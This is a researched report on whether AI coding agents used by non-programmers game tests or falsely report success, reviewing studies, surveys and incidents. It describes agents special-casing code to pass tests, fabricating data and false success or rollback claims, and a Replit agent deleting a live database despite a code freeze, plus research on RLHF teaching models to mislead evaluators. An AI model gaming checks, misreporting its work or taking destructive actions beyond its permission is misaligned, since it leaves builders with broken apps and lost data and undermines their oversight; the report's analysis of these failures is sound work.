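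Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the company's best scores to date on its automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had broadened its alignment testing to include impossible tasks, but acknowledges that the testing still has limits. Because the audit covers many kinds of misbehaviour, its overall score can't be used to work out how often the model games tests or makes false reports. None of the rates above is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Claude's may not apply to it.

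### How much carries over to vibe coding

None of these studies tested an app-building platform, and apparently no one has published a rate of test gaming for Replit, Lovable or Bolt. The closest figure is Replit's internal count of broken features, which does not measure test gaming. Any estimate for these platforms therefore extrapolates from other settings.

Some of the gaming on benchmarks has no real counterpart in a builder's app. The company that makes Cursor audited how Claude Opus 4.8 solved tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which uses real bugs that programmers have already fixed. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding the existing fix instead of working one out. Nobody has published a fix for this studio's waiting list, so the agent would have to write one.

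The impossible tasks also exaggerate how often builders will meet gamed tests, since most of what builders ask for can be done. A builder's agent does sometimes face a similar problem, such as having to add card payments without the access key for the payment service, or to satisfy two requests that conflict. If this happened on one request in 20 (an invented figure), and the agent gamed the tests at Sonnet's overall rate of 22%, about one request in 90 would end in a gamed test. A rate of 22% on impossible tasks therefore doesn't mean that 22% of an app's features are fake.

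The studies might also understate the problem. In all of them, someone other than the agent supplied the tests. An agent that writes its own tests has less need for special cases, so a study that counts special cases could miss its gaming. Apps also grow over weeks of requests, while Ghosh's puzzles each involved a single function. The platforms' instructions to their agents are also unknown. They may already contain a sentence like the one that worked so well on Sonnet, or they may push the agent to finish quickly.

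SpecBench's most common failure, in which features work separately but not together, is probably the one that carries over best to booking apps, even though its tasks are compilers and databases. Builders ask for one feature at a time and try each one as it arrives, much as SpecBench's visible tests check features separately. The studio's waiting list and discount codes may each work on their own, but the app may charge the full price when a customer with a discount moves up from the waiting list. Zhao and colleagues found many more failures of this sort than deliberate exploits, so an ordinary mistake is the more likely explanation for the studio's overbooked class, though the evidence is too thin to say how much more likely.

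## Do builders who cannot code check the agent's work, and do they catch errors when they try?

If the studio's app drops a customer's discount when the customer moves up from the waiting list, the owner could find the fault by trying that sequence before her customers do, whether the cause was gaming or an ordinary mistake. The harm from either therefore depends partly on how much builders check and how well they catch errors. Most of the evidence on how much people check comes from their own accounts, while their ability to catch errors has mostly been studied in tasks other than building an app.

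### What people say they do

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents picked the description that fitted them best. The final sample had 54 non-developers, who had no formal training or professional experience in programming; 54 novices, who had taken courses or built small projects; and 54 professionals.

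All three groups tended to agree that the code sometimes looks correct but misbehaves when run, and that it is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed. The non-developers knew about the risk, at least in general terms.

The groups differed more in what they did when something broke. The table gives the median answer to each of six statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

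| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs AI code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tests or reviews AI code carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trusts AI code without fully understanding it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Asks the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Re-prompts instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sometimes gives up because the code makes no sense to them | 4 | 3 | 2 |

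Only the differences in the last two rows are significant. Non-developers re-prompted more than professionals did, and they gave up more often than either of the other groups. When asked separately how often they check AI-generated code before using it, about 45% of professionals said "always" and a similar share of novices said "often". Some non-developers said "never", but nobody in the other two groups gave that answer.

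The first four rows don't show a clear divide between careful experts and careless beginners. Professionals said they hand checks back to the AI about as readily as everyone else, and they were not significantly less willing to trust code they didn't fully understand. But similar answers may describe different behaviour, because the statement about careful checking covers both testing and reviewing. A professional who reads every line and a non-developer who clicks through the finished app could both agree with it.

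Fawzy and colleagues then looked at whether experience with the tools explained the differences. They built statistical models of re-prompting, giving up and frequency of checking that included each person's weekly hours of vibe coding, how long they had been doing it, and how much they coded without it. With these measures included, being a professional or a non-developer no longer predicted any of the three behaviours. People who did more coding of their own re-prompted less and checked more often. None of the measures significantly predicted giving up.

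Programming skill may still matter. Time spent coding without vibe coding is a rough measure of skill, perhaps a better one than the label a person chooses, so including it in the model removes much of the effect the label would otherwise show. The sample is also too small to rule out a real difference between the groups. For frequency of checking, the results are compatible with professionals having anything from 17% lower odds than non-developers to more than twice the odds.

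The survey's non-developers are an imperfect match for the studio owner. Most used ChatGPT, fewer than a third had made web or mobile apps, and only about 17% had used vibe coding for production work in their jobs. Over half did at least some coding without vibe coding, while 46% never did. A hobbyist has less reason to check a script than a business owner has to check a booking system, so checking may be more common where customers are involved.

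All of these answers are self-reports, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. The group labels were also somewhat unstable. Of 96 people who classified themselves twice, about four weeks apart, 25 chose a different group the second time, although only one moved between non-developer and professional. Fawzy and colleagues hypothesize that people at every level know the risks but need experience to act on that knowledge, and they suggest that researchers test this by watching what people do.

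According to Huang and colleagues, Chou and colleagues studied livestreamed vibe coding and saw people "dice rolling", or sending the same prompt again in the hope of a better result. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites another study, in which researchers observed beginners accepting generated code without validating it.

### What people write about checking

In their earlier review of blog posts and articles, Fawzy and colleagues identified 132 passages about checking. People described skipping checks altogether in 36% of the passages, trusting the code without verification in 18%, and leaving the checks to the AI in 10%, so in nearly two-thirds of the passages no person had properly checked the code. In another 29%, people tested or edited the code by hand. The remaining passages covered re-prompting, running the code once to see whether it worked, and confusion.

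These are percentages of passages, though, not people. One article could supply several, and some describe what other people do. One passage, for example, is a general statement that businesses often trust AI-generated code uncritically.

The selection rules cause a bigger problem. Fawzy and colleagues looked for accounts of vibe coding and counted minimal or no testing as evidence of it. They left out accounts by experienced developers who supervised the AI closely and skipped no checks. Accounts selected this way would include many skipped checks even if most builders did check the agent's work. They can show that some people skip checks and how people talk about it, but not how common this is among builders.

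In the survey, the typical respondent in every group denied running code unchecked, which suggests more care than the written accounts do. The true level of carelessness is probably somewhere between the two. Replit found that its users did not want to test their apps, which is closer to the written accounts.

### Errors in a plain-language explanation

A builder who checks the agent's work must also be able to recognise errors. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development could do so. All ten had degrees and used marketing data at work at least once a month, but none had professional experience in programming or data science.

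The participants read answers by Meta's AI model Llama 3.1 to eight business questions about 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company. The model had written and run code to produce each answer, but the participants saw only a plain-language account of the methods and results. Their job was to list anything wrong or missing.

The researchers did a lot to encourage suspicion. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before judging it, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay. Virk and Liu had also reviewed every explanation and corrected it where necessary so that it described the code faithfully, whereas a builder has no guarantee that an agent's closing message does so.

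Still, the participants didn't detect any of the flaws consistently. Many flaws were noticed by only one person, and some that could have led directly to a bad business decision were noticed by no one.

Participants could have spotted several of these flaws without knowing how to program. When asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. When asked why sales had peaked on certain dates, the AI ignored seasonal effects such as holidays. Most participants missed this, although seasonality is a familiar idea in marketing. When asked to maximise sales, the AI considered only levels of advertising and other factors that already appeared in the data. No participant pointed out that the company could spend more on advertising than it ever had.

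Participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. This is discouraging for app builders because many faults in apps are omissions. For example, the gamed booking code has no limit on class size, and a report describing what the code does may never mention a limit.

Together, the participants found a wide variety of genuine flaws, and nearly three-quarters of them involved technical content. But individual participants didn't find flaws reliably, and a builder working alone can't count on noticing a flaw that only one person in ten would notice.

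Virk and Liu then tried a clearer presentation with 18 new participants and new AI answers. Each person saw four answers set out in separate steps, and four that also offered two alternatives to each step. In one answer, the AI had tried only one price. Eight of the nine people who saw that answer with the steps alone noticed this, compared with four of the nine who also saw the alternatives. The alternatives were often technical, and two participants complained about this.

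On four of the other tasks, people who saw the version with alternatives did best by a wide margin, even though the flaws they found had little to do with those alternatives. Reading about other options may have made them think harder. But only nine people saw each version, so a few unusually careful readers could have produced the difference. Neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained why some people recognised the better alternatives and others did not.

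More explanation can also lead people to rely on an AI's wrong answers. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites experiments with AI decision aids in which explanations made people rely more on the AI whether or not it was right. Having people work on the problem before they saw the AI's answer reduced this overreliance but took more effort.

Virk and Liu's study applies more to reading an agent's report than to testing an app. Its participants had nothing to click on, and some wanted charts and concrete results. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". The studio owner can at least make a booking in a preview and see what happens. The participants also had to follow statistical methods, whereas she made up the rule about 12 places herself.

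### People who tested their own apps

In two case studies from late 2026, non-programmers found faults in apps. Both used Google AI Studio, which can generate an app from a description, and both worked in Romanian. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), a professor of primary school studies built an app for managing school trips. She first helped write a specification, then generated the app, tested it and corrected its bugs. The paper concludes that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help, although the tool still makes significant mistakes. The professor was better prepared than many builders, since she was already a skilled software user and had recently completed an online course in which she made more than 20 small projects with Google's AI.

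*Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes the other case, in which a non-developer and a developer worked through an app of medium complexity. The non-developer did about 80% of the tasks. Google AI Studio reported at every step that its code was verified, but the pair kept finding errors, some of them in the app's basic design. They caught these errors because they ignored the reports and followed a fixed testing procedure.

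One app can't prove, as the paper says it does, that even non-developers may obtain a bug-free app, and a developer was available for the remaining 20% of the work. "Bug-free" can only mean that the two testers found no more bugs. Both papers show that a motivated person without programming skills can catch real faults by using an app methodically, but they can't show how many such people would succeed or what they would miss.

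A thorough tester should expect to find errors. *FlowCheck* (2026), which presents a tool to help end users verify vibe-coded web apps, tested the same four apps as built by Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable. Each system had to produce a first version of each app, then add a feature, reorganise the app and change an existing feature. Manual checks after each stage, against expectations written before anything was generated, found 23 distinct failures, with at least one for every app and every system. The prompts followed a script, so the count doesn't show how many failures a builder would have noticed and fixed along the way.

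People who rate AI output as they work seem to find far less wrong with it. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice software engineering students judged the AI's output in 962 exchanges. They rated it perfect in 790 (82%) and reported minor flaws in 167, which leaves five for anything worse. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the students were right, and much of the output may really have been good. But the students were less confident in their judgement when they had found a minor flaw than when they had found none. If this holds for builders too, they will be most confident in an app when they have noticed nothing wrong with it, even if they missed something.

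### Programmers misled by their own tests

Being able to read code doesn't solve the problem either. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues recruited ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python. For each difficult programming problem, the students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a language model was correct. They could read the code and run their own tests. A fully confident decision earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was not.

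The programs came from a small model before and after reinforcement learning. The paper's title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. For the programming part, however, Wen and colleagues replaced human ratings with an automatic reward, which the model earned whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They considered this a fair imitation of how people check code because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

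The students approved more of the model's programs after it was trained, although it solved hardly any more of the problems. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students approved 29.6% of the wrong programs from before and 47.9% of those from after. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a drop in effort doesn't explain the change.

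Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the student's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests for the problem, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, with more tangled logic and less division into small functions. Students who couldn't understand it relied on their tests instead, much like a builder who tries out a few ordinary bookings.

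### What the critique leaves standing

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accept that training on human approval can reward misleading behaviour, but dispute whether the original study shows this happening under normal training. They examined the study's code and concluded that major bugs had probably inflated its results.

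Chandna and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns the other half of the study, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The training software cut the stories so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that awarded the rewards never saw the story. The model in training therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to give convincing answers. When they reran one version of this experiment with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised the model's accuracy above 70% and the reward hacking disappeared.

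They didn't rerun the programming half or repeat any of the human evaluations, but they found that the training software had cut off about a third of the programming prompts and had limited the length of the model's programs. The length limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. This could explain part of the effect on the students, but nobody has measured how much.

The reward for passing the two easiest tests is also open to criticism. It taught the model to pass easy tests like those the students wrote, which made the result likely. In support of this reading, Wen and colleagues report that when they rewarded the model for correctness instead, it solved more problems and its wrong programs misled people far less often.

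Wen and colleagues respond to the critique that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also lack the time and information to check everything. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions these choices, which suggests to them that the choices were bugs. Wen and colleagues stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, though they accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

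The study supports the conclusion that if training rewards a model for passing simple checks, a person's simple checks become worse at revealing its mistakes. But it can't show that the companies behind today's coding agents are training them to fool people, because it used a small model from before 2025, and a company that trains its models against better tests may get a different result.

The critique also does little to undermine the lower of the two approval rates, which was measured before the disputed training. People who could program, had ten minutes and stood to earn a bonus still approved 29.6% of the wrong programs. In the invented example of 100 features, gamed tests let through 27 broken features and 70 that worked. A checker who approved all the working features and 29.6% of the broken ones would leave eight broken features, about 10% of all those approved. At 47.9%, 13 would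 remain, or about 16%. Both results are better than the 28% that the gamed tests alone would leave, so an imperfect check still helps.

Programmers also have trouble judging checks that an AI has written. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested them on postconditions, which are statements of what must be true after a piece of code has run. For the yoga app, a postcondition might state that no class has more than 12 people booked. The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct postconditions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. In the most lopsided case, 92% accepted the correct version but only 10% rejected the incorrect one. Their confidence averaged about four out of five whether they were right or wrong. A studio owner who asks a programmer friend to review the agent's tests may therefore get a confident but wrong answer.

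None of these percentages applies directly to the owner. Wen and colleagues did not test less skilled evaluators, and they recommend that somebody should. The owner can't read code, so she will probably approve more faults than the students did when the faults appear only in the code or only with inputs she never tries. But she has more than ten minutes, and her rules are far simpler than the puzzles in the study, so she may do better than the students on a fault that shows up on the screen and breaks a rule she knows well, such as a wrong class price.

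## Which reported failures involved false tests or false reports?

Builders' public accounts of failed projects include several false reports by agents but hardly any clear case of a gamed test. The most famous account, by the venture capital investor Jason Lemkin, comes closest to describing one. In July 2025 he spent about 100 hours building an app with Replit's agent and posted about it on X as he went. The story made the news because the agent deleted his database, but he had already complained that it invented data and lied about a test.

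### Jason Lemkin's project, day by day

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a company that supports and funds software entrepreneurs. Fortune's report that July called him a software engineer, but his later account, in SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, doesn't support that. He was trying to build a matchmaking platform for founders and vice-presidents, based on SaaStr's contacts. According to The Stack (2025), Replit's agent was using Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced.

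Gil, in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, quotes Lemkin at first calling the project "more addictive than any video game I've ever played". By the fourth day, Gil reports, the agent was overwriting parts of the app on its own to fix bugs. It produced fake reports, added people who didn't exist and began replacing real database entries with invented ones. It also created a second, fake algorithm that made the system appear to work.

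On 17 July, the eighth day, Lemkin posted that the agent had been deceptive all day. He wrote that it kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and was "lying about our unit test". (A unit test checks one small piece of a program, such as a single function.) TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes the post in full. Lemkin also had the agent write an apology email, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* says he found lies or half-truths in it.

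The next day he found that the agent had deleted the live database, even though he had declared a code freeze, which barred it from changing anything without his explicit permission. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

The agent then told him that he couldn't get the data back. Replit's rollback feature returns a project to an earlier saved state, but the agent claimed that it didn't work for databases and that every version of the database was gone. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* quotes his later post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Gil and Fortune both say that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback and mentioned database changes.

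Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded on 20 July. He called the deletion unacceptable and said Replit had started to separate the development database from the live one. He also promised a chat-only mode, in which builders could plan without the agent touching the code. NDTV (2025) quotes his promise of a refund and a postmortem. According to TechTarget, he added that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, which may explain its mistake about the rollback.

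Those measures dealt with the deletion and the ignored freeze but not with invented data or false test results, although Replit later introduced automatic testing of apps. Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin wouldn't trust Replit with further projects, but he kept using it, and SaaStr's main AI site runs entirely on Replit.

### What Lemkin showed and what he only said

The deletion is well established, since Lemkin posted screenshots of the agent's messages about it and Masad confirmed it. The agent's claim about the rollback was false, because the rollback worked. That claim made the situation sound worse than it was, so it was a false report but not a false claim of success.

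The evidence for the earlier complaints is weaker. As The Stack notes, Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't check what he had asked for when the invented people appeared. The invented people may have begun as ordinary mock data. Overwriting real entries with invented ones is much harder to excuse, but the published reports don't show how much of that happened.

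Gil doesn't say how Lemkin discovered the fake algorithm. If it worked as he described, it came close to test gaming, since it made the matching look right without doing it. But an abandoned first attempt, or a fallback that displayed sample matches, might have looked much the same to him. In SaaStr's account, Lemkin recalls that he couldn't find out why the matching algorithm broke and couldn't trust it when it seemed to work.

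The phrase about the unit test could describe at least three things. The agent may have reported a pass for a test that had failed or never run, which would be a false success claim. It may have rigged the test or special-cased the code to pass it. Or the test may really have passed but checked too little to justify what the agent said about it. Telling these apart would require the code and the raw test output, and Lemkin published neither.

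Later coverage presented the accusation as more certain. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) states as fact that Replit lied and produced fake data to hide its mistakes. Much of the coverage relies on the same series of posts, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence.

Lemkin's later account better describes everyday false reports. He says he wasted countless hours because he believed the agent's reports that features were "working perfectly", and that builders should expect false test results. He advises newcomers to have an agent build an ambitious app in 10 to 15 minutes, then spend an hour clicking on everything. He predicts that half the buttons won't work and most features will show fake data. These are one user's impressions, but he built five apps that people use, so he isn't simply hostile to the tools.

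### Why the agent's "panic" explains nothing

Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. It agreed that it had, and later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to score the disaster out of 100, it gave 95. Headlines and articles repeated these lines, which read like a confession.

When a language model is asked to explain a mistake, it generates a plausible explanation rather than looking up a record of why it issued the command. People often say they panicked when they explain their own mistakes, so a model may produce the same explanation.

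Commenters in a Hacker News discussion of another deletion, which frontpage reproduces, debated whether a model can explain its own actions. One thought that a model asked for its reasons can only role-play a person answering. Another replied that it can at least reread the session log, where it may notice a failed command more quickly than the user would. A third suggested giving the model an invented history and asking why it did those things, and said it would explain actions it never took. The commenters are anonymous and reported no experiment, but the distinction between what an agent did and why it did it is sound. An agent's confession can help someone find the relevant command in the log, but it provides very little evidence of why the agent ran that command.

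An agent's confession needs checking even as an account of events. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback in the same conversation. The wording of a confession can also change when others retell it. SaaStr's account gives what it calls the exact message from the agent, but that message doesn't match the wording that news reports took from Lemkin's screenshots. It opens with "JFC", an exclamation that ITPro quotes from Lemkin's own post about the rollback, though the agent may have used it as well.

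### A folder that did not exist

A few days after Lemkin's deletion, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025) quotes him as saying he is not a developer but a "curious PM" (product manager) trying out vibe coding. Mashable contacted him through a matching X profile to confirm that he had written the post.

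Gupta left better evidence than Lemkin. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to his bug report and to what he presented as a record of the full terminal session. ITPro reports the GitHub post has disappeared, but WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes his analysis in detail.

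He had asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the command had succeeded and issued Windows commands to move the files, one after another, to the nonexistent folder.

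When the destination of a Windows move command doesn't exist, Windows treats the destination as a new name for the file. If the missing folder was called "project" and the files were A, B and C, Windows would rename A to "project", then overwrite it with B, then overwrite B with C, leaving only C. Gupta concluded that this had happened to his files.

Gupta noticed the problem when he looked for the new folder and couldn't find it. The agent tried to undo the moves but couldn't, and wrote that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically". It correctly identified the folder command as the likely cause, but it also said that the files had gone to an unknown location, whereas by Gupta's analysis most of them no longer existed.

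This case involved no test, so it was not test gaming. The agent made a wrong assumption about one step and then ran destructive commands based on it. Gupta's main criticism was that the agent never checked whether the folder existed after trying to create it, which would have taken one more command. An agent that skips such checks while building an app could make a false success claim, for instance if it tries to save a booking, ignores the error and reports that bookings now work.

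It is unclear how well Gupta can program. He could explain the failure command by command, and he was comparing Gemini CLI with Claude Code at the time. Most people who can't read code would have known only that their files were gone.

### An app that looked finished

Stack Overflow's *A new worst coder has entered the chat* (2025) is a first-hand account by a writer at the programming website. She was much more like the yoga studio's owner and didn't know where to find the terminal on her computer. For a contest, she asked Bolt to build an app where Reddit users could review terrible bathrooms.

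Ten minutes later she had a page with a rating scale and a place to write reviews. It looked like an app, but she couldn't submit a review, and red error messages appeared. She told the agent that the app didn't work, then spent about 45 minutes pasting in error messages that she didn't understand. Bolt explained each fix, but she couldn't understand the explanations either. Eventually the app accepted reviews, and her colleagues started adding their least favourite bathrooms.

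Ryan Donovan, a technically trained colleague, discovered without opening the code that nothing prevented outsiders from getting at the stored data. He used the browser's inspect feature, which shows what a web page is made of and what data it exchanges. Friends who worked as developers then read the code and found it messy and hard to follow, with one very large block that should have been several smaller ones. One of them added, "There are no unit tests."

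The author took this to mean that her friend couldn't tell whether the parts of the app made sense or could exist on their own. She didn't know what a unit test was, so she was unlikely to notice that the app had none. Bolt's agent hadn't written any tests, so it hadn't gamed any, and she doesn't describe it telling her that the data was secure. Bolt left out a protection that neither it nor the author checked for.

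The stakes were low because the most sensitive data in the app was complaints about bathrooms. The same gap in the studio's app would expose customers' details.

### DAPLab's nine patterns

Researchers at Columbia's DAPLab looked for failures systematically by building 15 or more apps with Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. They recorded every failure they met, from small display faults to crashes, and sorted the hundreds they found into nine patterns.

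Columbia DAPLab contrasts ordinary bugs, which cause crashes and red text, with vibe coding bugs, which it calls silent, but not all of its examples are silent. The last column of this table is a judgement about what a builder would notice in each example.

| Pattern | DAPLab's example | Would a builder notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Display does not match the request | A calendar appears as one vertical list | Yes, at once |
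| App loses track of its current state | A task dragged down a to-do list lands in the wrong place | Yes, after dragging a task |
| Wrong business rule | A discount applies to single items instead of the whole order | Only by working out the right total |
| Wrong use of stored data | An update to a work ticket uses the wrong ID number | Perhaps later, when a record won't load or change |
| Broken link to an outside service | A stock sentence replaces the AI summary | Only if the sentence doesn't fit |
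| Security hole | Ordinary users get answers drawn from private administrators' code | No, unless they log in as an ordinary user |
| Repeated code | Two functions contain the same setup code | No, until a later change misses one copy |
| Poor awareness of the existing code | The agent rewrites a standard algorithm that it could have imported | No |
| Hidden errors | The screen stays on "Generating…" while the error goes to the developer console | Partly, because the delay shows but the reason doesn't |

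None of the nine patterns involves test gaming or what agents say about their work. The study recorded faults in the apps, so it can't show how often the agents had reported faulty work as finished. The broken link and the hidden error come closest to false reports, because the app itself gives a misleading impression. DAPLab attributes the faults to agents favouring code that runs over code that is correct.

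The researchers could also open the developer console and read the code, which is how they knew that the "Generating…" message hid a failure. A builder who saw the same screen would probably wait a while and try again.

### Later accounts

In late 2025, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece lost the contents of his D: drive while using Antigravity, Google's agent-based coding tool. The Register calls him Tassos M. at his request. He knew a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript and wanted software that would sort photographs by rating. The agent wrote that its command to clear a project's temporary files appeared to have targeted the whole drive. He had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking, and he accepted some of the responsibility. He had copies of most of the files on another drive. Google said it was investigating what "this developer" had encountered.

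Fortune (2026) reported in March that an agent had erased the production system of a user named Grigorev. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat the real system as a duplicate that was safe to delete. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and carry out the changes. Neither his case nor the photographer's involved a test or a claim that something worked.

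Another 2026 case does include a false claim, but the person affected was a developer. According to *Gemini Broke A Live Portal For 33 Minutes, Deleted 28,745 Code Lines*, Gemini changed 340 files and then altered a setting that sent visitors to a service that didn't exist. The portal was down for 33 minutes, and Gemini then falsely reported a fix. The developer traced the behaviour to a third-party software package that had planted hidden instructions in the project. The package's name is easily confused with Google's Antigravity. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how Gemini behaves in an ordinary project than the headline suggests.

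The 2026 account closest to a builder's problem is a complaint on Google's developer forum, *Complaints about Gemini and its CLI*. A user asked Gemini to review some changes, and it found nothing wrong. The user was briefly reassured, then suspicious, because "my coding skills are not that good". Using other AI systems and their own rereading and testing, the user found many bugs and discovered that a security feature had disappeared between two versions. Gemini started to find the problems when the user added a warning that mistakes could seriously affect people.

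Nobody has verified that account, and a review can miss bugs without any intention to mislead. But the builder still received a false report that the code was fine. This builder had a second opinion available and could read at least some of the code. A builder without either might have published the app.

The table sorts the individual cases by what went wrong.

| Case | False test or success claim | Destructive action | Missing protection |
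|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin, Replit | Alleged, details unknown | Deleted live database | Live and development databases not separate |
| Gupta, Gemini CLI | No test; agent assumed a failed step had worked | Overwrote files | None reported |
| Stack Overflow writer, Bolt | None reported | None | Stored data open to outsiders |
| Tassos M., Antigravity | None reported | Deleted contents of a drive | Agent could run commands without approval |
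| Grigorev | None reported | Erased production system | Agent could make and run changes unsupervised |
| Portal developer, Gemini | False claim of a fix | Took portal offline | Hidden instructions in a third-party package |
| Forum user, Gemini | False all-clear | None | Security feature lost during changes |

Three of the seven reported failures include a false claim about a test or about whether the software worked, if Lemkin's complaint counts. None includes a confirmed case of test gaming. Vibe coding stories often involve security leaks, including some that harmed app users, but an open database isn't evidence of gaming. Such a case involves a false success claim only if the agent said it had secured the data or tested the protection.

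### Why these cases cannot give a rate

A failure becomes public only if somebody notices it, connects it with the agent and decides to publish it. Lost files are easy to notice, as when Gupta looked for a folder and it wasn't there. A gamed test can leave the builder with a passing result and an app that seems to work, so the builder may see nothing to report.

Suppose 1,000 builders lose data and another 1,000 have an app with a gamed test. If 900 of the first group notice the loss, 50 of the second discover the gaming, and one in 50 of those who notice goes public, there will be 18 stories about lost data and one about gaming. Data loss would look 18 times as common as gaming, even though both happened equally often. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in how easily people notice the two failures would skew the count toward the more noticeable one.

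Incident databases don't remove this distortion. The AI Incident Database generally requires that someone has already reported an incident elsewhere, and the OECD's monitor gathers cases automatically from news sources, so counts from both depend on what reporters and users choose to write about. For example, Lemkin says all five of SaaStr's live apps have trouble with email and scheduled messages sometimes stop going out. That can lose a business customers, but news outlets are unlikely to report it.

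Publicity can also exaggerate a problem. Lemkin had an audience, and The Stack questioned whether he was trolling for engagement. An agent that apologizes profusely makes a better story than one that quietly gets a price wrong. Lovable alone reports more than a million new projects a week, so even several hundred dramatic cases would be compatible with a very low failure rate. A shortage of new stories from novices wouldn't show that the tools had improved, since later cases of wiped drives are less newsworthy than the first.

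In the seven cases, no builder who can't read code found a special case or a weakened test. Agents may rarely game tests in real projects, or they may do it often without these builders noticing, because finding a special case or a weakened test usually requires reading the code.

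## Can the platforms' automatic testing replace a builder who can judge the code?

Replit and several competitors now use another AI agent to check an app. The agent opens the app in a browser, clicks through it much as a customer would, and reports what doesn't work. If it reliably found the faults that special cases cause, a builder wouldn't need to find the special cases in the code.

### A taxi passenger with no steering wheel

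Replit assumes that its customers can't supervise a coding agent. In *The Three Pillars of Autonomy*, a talk to software engineers, Michele Catasta (2025), Replit's president and head of AI, compares coding agents to self-driving cars. Many agents need a user with technical knowledge, just as a Tesla in self-driving mode needs a licensed driver at the wheel for the rare event that the software can't handle. Catasta wants Replit to be like a Waymo taxi, whose passenger needs no licence, because "I can't trust our users to make technical decisions".

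Unlike a taxi passenger, who can see whether the car has reached the right address, the owner of the yoga studio may not learn that her waiting list is fake until 13 people arrive for a class with 12 mats.

Catasta also reported that in Replit's internal evaluations, more than 30% of features were broken when the agent first connected them, and almost every app had at least one broken feature. He gave no sample size and didn't describe how Replit had tested the features, but the two results are consistent. If each feature independently has a 30% chance of being broken, an app with five features has an 83% chance of containing a broken one, and an app with ten has a 97% chance. The figures date from late 2025 and describe features before any automatic testing, so they are weak evidence of what builders receive from today's agents.

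The first version of Replit's agent, released in September 2024, relied on users to test the app by clicking around and reporting problems. Catasta says users didn't want to spend time on this, which he considers reasonable because the work is extremely tedious. They also couldn't give the agent the technical details it needed to make repairs.

He calls the hidden failures "painted doors." In a December 2025 post on its site, Replit calls them "Potemkin interfaces," after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. For example, a button may have no code attached to it, or a customer list may show mock data instead of records from the database.

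Replit's post links Potemkin interfaces to reward hacking. As with special-casing, a convincing screen can score as well as a working feature if the grader checks mainly what is on the screen. This can happen even without written tests, because a builder who approves a feature after looking at the preview is also grading it by its appearance.

Showing that training causes the problem is harder. Replit builds its agent on other companies' models, so it can see what the models do better than it can see how their developers trained them. An agent could also produce the same screen without gaming a test, by laying out the page with sample data and stopping before it has connected everything. Catasta himself blames the "laziness" of the most advanced models, which sometimes report a task as complete when it isn't.

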